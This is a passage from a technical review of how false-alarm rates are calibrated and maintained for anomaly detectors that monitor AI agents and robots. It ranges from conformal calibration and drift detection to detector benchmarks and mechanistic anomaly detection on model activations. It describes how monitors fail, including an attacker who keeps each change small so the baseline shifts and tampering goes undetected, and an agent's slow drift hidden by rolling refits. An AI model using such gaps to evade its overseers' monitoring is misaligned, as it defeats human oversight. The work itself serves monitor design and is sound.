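With a history of five predictions, a threshold set on individual predictions at a 5% target escalated 14% of clean predictions. Calibrating on whole engine histories reduced this to 3.4%. With a history of 30 predictions, both methods escalated 2.7%, so calibrating on individual predictions does not always fail. Arunkumar and colleagues prove a bound on the average share of an engine's predictions that the monitor escalates, which is weaker than a bound on the chance of any alarm during a run. Their bound requires the same minimum number of clean histories, 19 for a 5% target and 99 for 1%. With only 50 histories and a 1% target, their monitor never escalated anything.

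### Two monitors for robots

Robotics researchers also calibrate on whole runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC, a monitor for robots that plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so that successive plans overlap in time. At each planning step, STAC samples many plans, measures how far the distribution of the overlapping actions has moved since the previous step, and adds this to a running total. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right builds up a high total. The total never falls, so its final value is the highest in the run. Agia sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of final totals from successful runs, for a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

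In a simulation of two robots closing a box, STAC detected 99% of failures and flagged 6% of successful runs. On a real robot that pushes a chair, it detected eight of ten failures and flagged one of ten successes. The calibration set for the real robot had only ten runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

STAC is much weaker when a robot fails without behaving erratically, for example by stalling or by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. It caught 44% of such failures. Adding a model that assesses the robot's progress from video raised this to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points. Agia offers no guarantee on detection and notes that one would require data from failed runs.

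Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, monitor vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their detector trains on both successful and failed runs, so it isn't one-class, but they calibrate it only on successful runs. Because normal scores change during a run, they use 30% of the calibration runs to estimate the score's mean and spread at each step. For each remaining run, they record the largest number of spreads by which the score exceeds the mean. They use these maxima to set how many spreads above a step's mean the score must be to trigger an alarm.

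They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of normal runs that raise no alarm. Chance is 0.5. For the robot model π₀, the detector scored 0.89 both on tasks it had trained on and on new ones. With a single threshold for all steps, those scores fell to 0.73 and 0.70. For another robot model, π₀.₅, the detector scored 0.86 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new ones. STAC did far worse here than in Agia's tests, scoring 0.62 on familiar tasks and 0.49 on new ones for π₀, so its success at closing boxes doesn't carry over to every robot and task.

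All these figures are averages over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, which would give the refund operator 1,500 to 2,500 false alarms a month. Balanced accuracy also can't show whether the false-alarm rate stayed at its target, because it combines that rate with the detection rate. Park and colleagues say exchangeability holds only approximately for new tasks, because the calibration runs come from familiar ones.

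### When new runs stop resembling old ones

Agia's experiments show how badly calibration can fail without exchangeability. Besides STAC, Agia tested detectors that compare the robot's observations with those from the calibration runs. When the boxes had familiar sizes, these detectors flagged 2% to 5% of successful runs. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the robot succeeded in 41% of runs, and the detectors flagged all of those successful runs. STAC's false-alarm rate rose only from 6% to 7%, presumably because a successful robot plans consistently whatever the size of the box. Calibration is therefore more durable if the score measures something that stays the same when the surroundings change.

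For the refund agent, even a change in what customers ask for can shift the false-alarm rate. Suppose 70% of its normal runs are refunds and 30% are exchanges. If the alarm flags 0.4% of the refunds and 2.4% of the exchanges, the overall rate is 1%. If a holiday season reverses the mix, the rate rises to 1.8%, even though the agent handles each request just as before.

New kinds of runs can do more damage. If a share ε of normal runs is of a kind that the log never contained, and the rest are as before, the false-alarm rate can reach

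(1 − ε)(1 − α) + ε.

With α = 0.99, a new repair service that accounts for 5% of runs could raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 6%. A new tool could have the same effect in the runs that use it, and a new model version could affect every run. If the new version always looks up an order twice, for example, all refunds move to a different place in feature space. The rate can then be anywhere between 0 and 100%. A fall may be harder to notice than a rise, because the reviewers get less work.

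### Detecting the change

Because the alarm tests each run separately, it can miss a change that shows only over many runs. Conformal martingales accumulate the evidence from all of them. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain them as a betting game that is fair as long as the runs are exchangeable. The operator starts with a capital of 1 and, after each run, multiplies it by

εp^(ε−1),

where ε, now a setting of the game, lies between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, so nobody can expect to get rich from this game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. An operator who raises the alarm at a capital of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the agent.

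Suppose the agent changes and its p-values are now spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.15 per run, so capital that starts at 1 takes about 30 runs to reach 100. But the capital shrinks during normal runs, and after 1,000 of them it is typically so low that the same change takes about 1,300 runs to detect. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software includes a version that detects late changes faster because it keeps starting new bets.

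*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how p-values from one shared calibration set depend on each other. If the set happens to contain unusually low scores, all new runs look a little too extreme. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence can raise the false-alarm rate of Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, from a nominal 5% to 20.5% when there are three new runs for every calibration run and large numbers of both. A martingale based on a fixed calibration set has the same weakness. The operator can get the exact bound by ranking each run among all earlier ones, breaking ties at random.

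A martingale alarm also doesn't distinguish a harmless update from an agent that has started to misbehave. Someone has to look at the recent runs and decide whether to count them as normal from now on.

### Correcting for a change in the mix of tasks

If only the mix of requests has changed, the operator can calibrate refunds and exchanges separately. Each kind then has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so any mix of them does too. Each kind needs its own 99 runs, which may be hard to collect for rare requests.

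Weighting is an alternative when there are too many kinds for this. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a weighted p-value, in which each calibration run is weighted by how much more or less common runs like it have become. In the holiday season, an exchange counts 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times and a refund 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 times. Because the weights are uneven, the 9,999 calibration runs provide only about as much information as 5,700 equally weighted ones.

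Weighting can't correct for a kind of run that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no such runs to weight. Weighting is also valid only if normal behavior for a given request is unchanged, which rules out most new model versions. In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

The operator should base the weights on what customers ask for, not on what the agent does. Suppose the weights depended on the number of tool calls, and the agent began getting stuck in loops. Long runs would become more common, the few long runs in the calibration set would get large weights, and the loops would start to look normal.

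### Refitting on recent runs

After a change of model or tools, the operator needs new calibration runs. Collecting enough to reset the threshold is quick. At 10,000 runs a month, 99 runs arrive in about seven hours, and confirming that they are all normal takes about eight hours at five minutes each. Until then, the new version has no valid threshold, so the operator might start it on a small share of customers and review every run. If the old scoring rule no longer separates normal runs from failures, the operator also has to estimate the region again, which takes far more data.

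Refitting the threshold on a schedule can hide slow drift, though many operators will prefer it because the threshold then reflects recent runs. Suppose scores follow a Gaussian whose mean rises by 0.05 standard deviations each week because the agent is gradually becoming more generous with refunds. An operator who refits every week sees a steady false-alarm rate of about 1.1%. After a year, the mean has moved by 2.6 standard deviations, and the original threshold would flag 61% of runs.

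An attacker can exploit a monitor that updates its standard of normal behavior using the predictions it accepts. Arunkumar and colleagues simulated an attacker who tampers with an engine's sensor readings to trigger needless maintenance. By tampering with a single reading, the attacker could succeed undetected in 4.6% of cases with healthy engines. An attacker who tampered continuously, keeping every change small enough to pass, succeeded in 64%. Each accepted prediction entered the history used to judge the next one, so the attack shifted what counted as normal. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a stricter threshold only slows such an attacker, and that stopping one requires a reference the attacker can't influence.

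The refund operator can get some of this protection by keeping the original calibration runs and regularly comparing recent runs with them. The rolling threshold keeps the number of alarms manageable, while the fixed comparison shows how far the agent's behavior has moved since calibration. With this comparison, however, a person must judge the legitimate changes too.

### Failures among the calibration runs

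Nobody will read thousands of recent runs to make sure that they are all normal, so some failures will end up in the calibration set. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out the effect. If the set contains n₀ normal runs and n₁ failures, the false-alarm rate is at most

(1 − α) − (α − q) n₁/(n₀ + 1),

where q is the expected share of these failures that score at or below the threshold. If the score is any good, q is less than α, so contamination makes the alarm more cautious. Bashari and colleagues observed this on nine datasets.

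Some of the lost alarms are true ones. Suppose that 200 of 9,999 calibration runs are failures and that they all score higher than every normal run. At a target of 1%, the alarm goes off above the 100th highest score, which is in the middle of the failures' scores. This eliminates false alarms but also cuts the detection rate by about half. If the 200 failures instead look ordinary, like refunds to the wrong card, then q = 1 and the bound on the false-alarm rate rises only to 1.02%. Moderate contamination therefore threatens detection much more than it threatens premise 3.

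Deleting the highest-scoring runs as presumed failures can raise the false-alarm rate. If the set was clean, deleting its top 1% roughly doubles the rate, to 2%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label a limited number of the highest-scoring runs, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed failures. In their experiments, this improved detection without pushing false alarms above the target. Labeling the top 200 runs would take the refund operator about 17 hours.

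Failures in the part of the log used to fit the region can also distort the region itself. But *Nonparametric Assessment of Contamination in Multivariate Data* (Scott and Kolaczyk, 2007) proves that if failures follow the reference measure μ, they leave the family of minimum-volume sets unchanged and alter only the share of the log that each set holds. If a share π of the log is failures, the set G that holds a share α of the normal runs holds (1 − π)α + πμ(G) of the log. For α = 0.99, π = 0.02 and μ(G) = 0.05, that is 97.1%. Calibration on clean runs would find the right set without this calculation. The result doesn't cover failures that cluster, such as those caused by a single bug.

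### Current practice

Published advice favors frequent refitting. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on measures such as tool selection and how often the agent hands over to a human. It suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns against setting a baseline at deployment and never updating it, because such a baseline will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

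In the same guidance, AWS promises early warning of gradual shifts, such as a slowly rising rate of handovers. A rolling window makes these shifts harder to detect because it adapts to unwanted drift as readily as to legitimate change. AWS also recommends tracing behavioral changes to model or configuration updates, which would help reviewers more with sudden changes than with slow ones.

A weekly window contains about 2,300 of the refund agent's runs, enough to keep the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate to about 0.2 percentage points if next week's runs resemble this week's. The AWS guidance covers summary measures, not individual runs, and doesn't set a false-alarm rate.

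Many organizations have no baseline for normal agent behavior. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reports on a survey of security professionals published that November by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioral security products. Roughly half of the organizations keep baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Nearly half of respondents said their organizations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining agent baselines, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. Abnormal AI commissioned the survey and benefits from interest in the subject, and respondents were assessing their own organizations, so the results are weak evidence of how well the baselines work.

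Before calibrating, an operator has to know which agent produced which activity to assemble a set of comparable runs. In the survey, a security chief described agent activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team may see the network traffic from such an agent without being able to tell which agent produced it.

### Whether the rate can be set and kept

Under modest conditions, the operator can set the false-alarm rate at a chosen value, as the first half of premise 3 claims. The operator needs 99 normal runs for a target of 1%, and a few thousand to get a rate reliably close to it. An alarm that checks every step needs no more runs than this if the operator calibrates on whole runs.

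The false-alarm rate won't stay at its chosen level without regular maintenance. An operator who knows about a change can usually recalibrate within a day or two, and a martingale can detect many unannounced changes. Statistics alone can't solve slow drift, because a threshold that is updated to follow the agent no longer measures how far the agent has moved, while a fixed threshold eventually flags legitimate behavior. A person has to decide which changes to accept, and this takes some of the attention that the alarm was meant to save.

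## One-class detectors and their results on high-dimensional data

Calibration on held-out runs controls the false-alarm rate of any score, but the score determines which failures the alarm catches. Some scores provably lead to the minimum-volume set as the log grows, while others have only experimental support.

### Balls, bumps and nearest neighbors

Devroye and Wise's union of balls approaches the support only if the radius shrinks as the log grows, because large balls cover space that normal runs never enter. If the radius shrinks too fast, gaps open between the balls. *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) restates the result that the estimate converges in probability if the radius goes to zero more slowly than n^(−1/d), where n is the number of logged runs and d is the number of features. A log 100 times longer therefore lets the operator shrink the balls about tenfold with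 two features, but by only 0.6% with 768.

The union of balls can also be seen as a simple density estimate. *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) describes it as the region where a kernel density estimate, the average of bumps centered on the logged runs, is above zero when each bump is a flat ball. Raising the threshold above zero removes places that only one stray run covers and gives the plug-in estimator of a density level set. In *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015) object that this approach estimates the whole density when the operator needs only one level set.

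Nearest-neighbor detectors (KNN) score a new run by its distance to its Kth nearest logged run, without estimating a density. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (Root, Saligrama and Qian, 2018) turns this distance into a p-value, the share of logged runs that are at least as far from their own Kth neighbor. If 60 of the refund agent's 10,000 logged runs are at least as isolated as the new one, the p-value is 0.006, and an alarm with a 1% false-alarm target goes off.

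Root and colleagues prove that, for a suitable K, this share converges to the share of normal runs where the density is no higher than at the new run. The accepted region therefore converges to the minimum-volume set. The proof requires independent runs and a density with bounded slope and curvature. Like other density-based alarms, this one implicitly assumes that μ is uniform.

The local outlier factor (LOF) also uses neighbors, but it compares the density around a run with the density around that run's neighbors, so it doesn't estimate a density level set. A refund slightly outside a tight cluster of refunds gets a higher score than an exchange in a loose cluster, even if the exchange is in a sparser region.

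### The one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, looked for a "simple" region that a new point leaves with a chosen probability ν. Their method, now known as the one-class support vector machine (SVM), maps each run x to a vector Φ(x) in a much larger space. The inner product of two such vectors is a kernel, usually the Gaussian one,

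k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²).

It equals 1 for identical runs and is close to 0 for runs many bandwidths σ apart. The method then looks for a hyperplane that separates most of the vectors from the origin by solving

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w is the direction of the hyperplane, ρ is its offset, and ξᵢ is the amount by which run i falls short of it. A smaller ν makes falling short more expensive. The solution accepts a new run x if

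Σ γᵢ k(x, xᵢ) ≥ ρ,

so the score is a weighted sum of similarities to the logged runs. The weights γᵢ add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn).

This cap on the weights explains the ν-property. The weights must add up to 1, so at least νn runs have a positive weight, which makes them support vectors. Every run strictly outside the region has the maximum weight, so there can be at most νn of them. With 10,000 runs and ν = 0.01, at most 100 runs lie outside the region and at least 100 are support vectors. Thomas and colleagues add that the share of runs outside the region and the share that are support vectors both converge to ν as the log grows, provided the distribution of runs has a density. They also note that with ν = 1 every weight is 1/n, and the score becomes an ordinary kernel density estimate.

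The ν-property controls how many runs the region holds, but not how large it is. Whether the region approaches the minimum-volume set remained an open question until Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, answered it. They studied an equivalent version in which a fixed penalty λ takes the place of ν. Its score converges to a truncated density, which is

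f(x)/2λ where f(x) ≤ 2λ, and 1 elsewhere.

The score becomes accurate where runs are sparse but does not reflect differences in density where runs are common. Thresholding the score gives a consistent estimate of any density level set whose level is below 2λ, which suits an alarm with α near 1.

The theorem requires a bounded density on a bounded region and a bandwidth σ that goes to zero at a suitable rate as the log grows. The convergence is also slow. Vert and Vert bound the error in the quantity the method minimizes, and under their most favorable smoothness condition the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(3d+4)). Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 runs is 0.16 with two features and 0.58 with ten.

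Thomas and colleagues found that the method can do badly on finite samples. In simulations with a mixture of Gaussians, no bandwidth gave a good approximation of the true minimum-volume set when they set ν so that the region held the required 95% of the sample. They got better regions by training with a larger ν, such as 0.4, and then moving the threshold until the region held 95% of a held-out sample. With a larger ν, more runs contribute to the score.

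Choosing the bandwidth σ remains a problem. Thomas and colleagues choose the value that gives the smallest regions, measuring volume with points drawn uniformly from a box around the data. They advise against such measures beyond about ten features, because in high dimensions almost none of these points land in the region. An operator with a 768-number embedding can't choose σ this way.

### Isolation forests and neural networks

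An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a run from the others. Each tree picks a feature at random, cuts it at a random value between its minimum and maximum, and repeats this on both sides. Suppose one stuck refund run took 40 calls and the other logged refunds took between one and ten. A first cut on the number of calls has a 30/39, or 77%, chance of falling between 10 and 40, which isolates the stuck run. A run of four calls takes more cuts. A run's score depends on the average number of cuts needed to isolate it over many trees.

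Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller note in *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) that isolation forests, like nearest-neighbor methods, in effect model a density. But the standard forest builds each tree from a small sample of fixed size, so a longer log doesn't make the trees' cuts finer. The region the forest marks as normal therefore needn't approach the minimum-volume set as the log grows.

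Klüttermann and colleagues describe a form that many neural detectors share. A network f learns to match a target g(x) on normal runs, and the score of a new run is the network's error on it, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖. In an autoencoder, the target is the input itself, which the network compresses to fewer numbers and then reconstructs. In Deep SVDD, the target is a single fixed point for all runs.

Training makes the error small for normal runs but doesn't ensure that it is large for abnormal ones. A flexible autoencoder with too little compression can learn to copy any input, according to the discussion of anomaly detection in *Machine Learning* (2025). A Deep SVDD network can learn to output the fixed point for every input. The usual safeguard is to remove the additive constants from its layers, which also limits the patterns it can learn.

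Klüttermann and colleagues propose a simpler detector, DEAN, which trains 100 small networks to output the number 1 for every normal run. DEAN takes each network's deviation from its average output, raises it to the ninth power and averages the results. One large deviation therefore outweighs many small ones, and a network that outputs 1 for everything has no effect on the score. The paper justifies DEAN with experiments and five design principles. DEAN doesn't assume a smooth density, but no theorem connects its region to the minimum-volume set.

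### ADBench

The standard comparison of such detectors is *ADBench* (Han, Hu et al., 2022), which tested 30 algorithms on 57 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and image processing. Fourteen of the algorithms used no labels and trained on 70% of each dataset, including the anomalies. All 30 ran at their default settings. None of the 14 was statistically better than the rest.

Results for a single detector varied widely between datasets. The isolation forest had an AUROC of almost 1 on *musk*, a dataset of molecules, but 0.38 on *yeast*, a dataset of proteins. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate anomalies as more normal than the normal data. Results also varied between detectors on the same dataset, such as *wine*, where the AUROCs of the 14 algorithms ranged from 0.26 to 0.91.

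The five text datasets are the closest to an agent's log. Han and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to turn each text into an embedding of 768 numbers. The best of the 14 detectors reached an AUROC of 0.72 on news articles and 0.51 on film reviews, where 0.5 is chance. Newer embeddings may help. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025) compared embeddings from several language models and found that embedding quality largely determined the results. Deep detectors had no advantage over KNN and the one-class SVM on these embeddings.

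To see which anomalies each method catches, Han and colleagues fitted models to the normal data and generated four kinds of artificial anomaly.

| Anomalies | How Han and colleagues made them | A comparable failure of the refund agent | Best detector without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | same clusters, with five times the variance | a few more look-ups than usual for this kind of refund | LOF |
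| Global | uniform over slightly more than each feature's range | a loop of forty calls | KNN |
| Dependency | features made independent of each other | a $300 refund for a $20 item | KNN |
| Clustered | normal data with its mean multiplied by five | many runs that hit the same bug | one-class SVM |

LOF was poor at detecting clustered anomalies, presumably because the members of a cluster are each other's neighbors and have similar densities. An operator who expects both loops and subtle deviations would therefore want more than one detector, though each additional detector uses up part of the false-alarm budget.

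On the real datasets, most methods designed for partial labels did better than the best method without labels when 1% of the anomalies in the training data were labeled. But on the artificial local anomalies, LOF beat XGBOD, a detector that uses labels, even when half of the anomalies were labeled. Han and colleagues suggest that local anomalies differ too much from each other for a sample to represent the rest. The refund operator's few known failures may therefore help detect repeated bugs but do little to detect new kinds of failure.

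When Han and colleagues added random noise features, up to half of the total, methods without labels lost up to 10% of their AUROC. Fully supervised methods lost at most 5%, because they can learn from labels which features to ignore. Repeated anomalies had a larger effect on the methods without labels, whose median AUROC fell by 16% when the data contained six copies of each anomaly.

### Clean training data and newer benchmarks

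Klüttermann and colleagues compared DEAN with 19 other algorithms on 121 datasets from ADBench. The algorithms were trained only on normal data, as a one-class alarm should be. According to *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026), ADBench has 47 tables and 10 image and text datasets that are split into 74 classes. About three fifths of the 121 results therefore come from embeddings of images and text, many of them closely related.

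*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) gives averages for only the 47 tables. Its detectors don't use labels, and up to 40% of the points in its data are anomalies.

| Detector | Mean AUROC, 121 datasets, clean training | Mean AUROC, 47 tables |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| LOF | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| DEAN | 0.78 | – |
| Autoencoder | 0.75 | – |
| Isolation forest | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One-class SVM | 0.72 | 0.73 |
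| Deep SVDD | 0.72 | – |
| Kernel density estimate | – | 0.71 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.61 | – |

The two columns cover different datasets, but results on the same dataset also suggest that clean training data matters most for the neighbor methods. On *pendigits*, a set of handwritten digits, LOF had an AUROC of 0.48 in ADBench, where the training data contained anomalies, and 0.99 with clean training data. KNN improved from 0.73 to 1.00, while the isolation forest improved only from 0.95 to 0.98. If the log contains several similar failures, a new failure of that kind has close neighbors and looks normal to the neighbor methods. An operator who can't clean the log may therefore do better with an isolation forest.

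No method in the clean comparison was significantly better than all the others. DEAN performed best on the larger half of the datasets, though its designers ran the comparison. They argue that benchmarks favor KNN and LOF because many of the datasets have few features, many samples and fairly simple anomalies. KNN and LOF must keep the whole log and search it for every new run.

ADBench's finding that no detector stands out no longer holds for data with anomalies left in. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) presents FOCUS, a pretrained network that takes a new dataset as input and needs no tuning for it. On the 47 tables, FOCUS was significantly better than every other detector tested, including the 13 from ADBench. However, *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still counts older methods such as isolation forests, KNN,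 LOF and one-class SVMs among the competitive baselines.

*MacrOData* (2026), a larger benchmark, may give firmer answers. It has 2,446 datasets, of which 790 contain real anomalies that are meaningful in their field, 856 contain statistical outliers and 800 are synthetic. Some of its test labels are private, which makes it harder to tune a detector to the test.

### Distances in many dimensions

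Klüttermann and colleagues blame the "curse of dimensionality" for the weakness of density methods on data with many features. One part of it is distance concentration, in which random points in many dimensions are all about equally far apart. This directly affects nearest-neighbor scores.

Suppose a normal run has d features, each an independent standard Gaussian. The squared distance between two random runs has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d), so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is √(2/d), which shrinks as d grows. For the distance itself, this ratio is about 52% with two features, 23% with ten and 2.6% with 768. In a log of 10,000 runs with two features, a typical run is about 0.02 from its nearest neighbor and about 5 from its farthest. With 768 features, these distances are about 36 and 43.

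The variation in the other features then masks an anomaly in one feature. The minimum-volume set for these Gaussian runs is a ball around the mean. Suppose the operator knows this ball exactly and sets the false-alarm rate to 1%.

| Features d | Detection rate if one feature shifts by 5 standard deviations | Detection rate if every feature shifts by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 86% | 4% |
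| 768 | 5% | 98% |

Adding features makes it easier to detect a failure that changes all of them a little, but harder to detect one that changes a single feature a lot. A text embedding spreads a change in wording over many coordinates, so it can help detect a run about an unusual subject. If the sign of trouble is one number, such as the size of a refund, the operator should make that number its own feature and use few others.

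Real features are rarely independent. If normal runs stay near a surface with about 20 dimensions, as some measurements on text suggest, distances vary by roughly 16%, and an anomaly off the surface can stand out clearly. The calculation for 768 independent features is therefore closer to a worst case than to what is likely in practice.

### When foreign images look more likely

The best-known failure of density-based detection is that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to foreign images than to images of the kind they were trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues drew attention to this in 2019. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) shows the effect with Glow, a normalizing flow (a network that computes an exact density by transforming the data into a simple distribution). After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Glow gave higher likelihoods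 to photographs of house numbers. It did the same after training on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones.

Changing coordinates can reverse a density ranking, but *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews three proposed explanations that don't rely on this. The first is that data may almost never fall where the density is highest. In the Gaussian example with 768 features, the density is highest at the mean, yet nearly all runs are at a distance of about 28 from it. Other researchers dispute that this explains the failures on images and attribute them to errors in the estimated density. A third group argues that likelihoods mostly reflect low-level features, such as local texture, that many sets of images share.

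The first explanation matters for minimum-volume sets even if it doesn't account for every failure on images. Suppose the refund agent starts treating customers more alike, so that each feature varies 10% less around the same mean. A detector that uses the ball holding 99% of normal runs then flags practically none of the new runs, because they are even closer to the center. A minimum-volume set includes the center because it has a high density and adds almost nothing to the volume.

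A typicality test flags runs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on each side, it detects about 93% of the runs in this example, but detection of runs that vary 10% more than normal falls slightly, from 92% to about 88%. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied such a test to single images with a newer kind of generative model and reports significant gains. The foreign images in that test included house numbers.

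Another remedy divides the likelihood by that of a second model, which represents foreign data, so that features common to both cancel. The second model in effect serves as the reference measure μ. According to *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a detector of this kind was the best generative method on a benchmark of unusual objects in road scenes. Its developers got even better results when they used a discriminative model, which learns to tell classes apart, in the ratio.

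Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, adds noise to each image before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images that are less similar to a stored set of normal ones. Normal images then receive higher likelihoods than abnormal ones, as expected, and the flow does not need retraining. The method also works when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image. Its success therefore seems to come mostly from the comparison with stored images, which resembles a nearest-neighbor score.

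The fixes concern images, but normalizing flows also ranked near the bottom of Klüttermann and colleagues' comparison, with a mean AUROC of 0.61 against 0.80 for KNN. This fits poorly with Kim, Phee and Yoon's earlier finding that density scores seldom do much worse than rival methods on ordinary tabular data. Both findings may be right, because the comparison's 121 datasets include many embeddings and flows can be sensitive to their settings. KNN is the safer first choice for an operator who works with embeddings.

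### Benchmarks that are too easy

A detector can also score well because the test is easy. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA and others, in which a detector has to find anomalies in measurements taken over time. They tried to solve each problem with one line of code that used only basic operations, such as flagging every point where the value jumps by more than a fixed amount. This worked for 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86%, which is competitive with many published detectors.

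Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings of their one-liners separately for each series, so their result shows that the anomalies are easy to separate, but not that a one-liner would find anomalies in a new series. They also found wrong labels, such as a flat stretch in which one part is labeled an anomaly and an identical part isn't. In some NASA datasets, more than half of the test data is one long anomaly, so they pose a different problem from the one an operator faces when 1% of runs are bad.

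Wu and Keogh's criticism concerns time series, so it doesn't show that the same share of ADBench is trivial. ADBench's image and text datasets have another limitation as tests of an overseer's alarm. Han and colleagues made them by treating one class as normal and a small sample of the other classes as anomalies, so an anomaly in a set of news articles is an article on another subject. An agent can make a mistake without changing the subject, for example by sending a refund to the wrong card. The film reviews may be a better comparison, because normal and abnormal reviews share a subject and differ in the opinion they express. Even with clean training data, LOF had an AUROC of only 0.54 on the reviews, compared with 0.67 to 0.83 on the news articles.

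### What an average AUROC hides

The refund operator needs to know what share of failures the alarm catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which a mean AUROC of 0.80 does not show directly. If the scores of normal and abnormal runs both follow Gaussians with the same spread, this share can be calculated from the AUROC. The last column assumes that 1% of runs need oversight.

| AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Precision |
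|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 7% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 46% |

If scores follow Gaussian distributions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would let the refund operator catch 13 of the 100 failures among 10,000 runs while reviewing 99 normal runs. Real scores may not be Gaussian. Without that assumption, an AUROC of 0.80 is compatible with any detection rate from 0 to 81% at a threshold that flags 1% of normal runs.

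In ADBench, the isolation forest and KNN both had an AUROC of 0.90 on *smtp*, a dataset of network connections, but the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.67 for KNN and 0.01 for the isolation forest. This area is roughly the average precision as the detection rate rises from 0 to 100%. The dataset has very few anomalies, so both areas depend on a handful of points.

The results on text look worse by the same measure. A detector that assigns random scores gets an area equal to the share of anomalies, which is 5% in these datasets. The best of the 14 detectors got 14% on news articles and 5% on film reviews.

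Averaging over datasets hides further differences. LOF's mean of 0.80 includes a perfect score on one set of handwritten digits and the 0.54 on film reviews, and an operator can't tell from the mean which of these datasets its own log resembles. A more useful test is to plant known failures, such as refunds to the wrong card, among held-out runs and count how many score above the calibrated threshold. This measures detection at the false-alarm rate the operator will use, but only for the kinds of failure the operator thought to plant.

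## Anomaly detection on a model's internal activations

A refund to the wrong card can look like a proper one in the log of tool calls. An operator could get more informative features by recording how the model computes its output. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the open model Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The operator collects activations on a trusted set of inputs that it knows the model handles properly, and flags a new input if its activations don't fit those from the trusted set. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model through an online service usually don't have.

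### Same output, different reason

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this approach in 2022 and called it "mechanistic anomaly detection". *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally.) Normally, the model predicts that a diamond will appear on camera because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is going to replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras, the model predicts the same images for a different reason. An overseer who sees only the predicted images can't tell these cases apart.

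Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model can process an unusual input normally, and it can also process an ordinary one abnormally. ARC therefore wants to find an explanation for the model's predictions on trusted cases and check whether that explanation also covers each new case.

The trusted set may contain a little tampering, so ARC chooses a threshold ε larger than the share of tampering. Any group of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on the trusted set might be the complete set of good ones. The alarm goes off if at least one such group fails to explain a new case. Choosing ε is like choosing α for a minimum-volume set, because a harmless mechanism that accounts for less than ε of the behavior also triggers the alarm.

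In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. Most experiments have instead taken the simpler approach of measuring how unusual the activations are compared with those on the trusted set.

### Scoring activations

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let m be the mean of the trusted activations and C their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. The score of a new input with activations x is

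D(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)].

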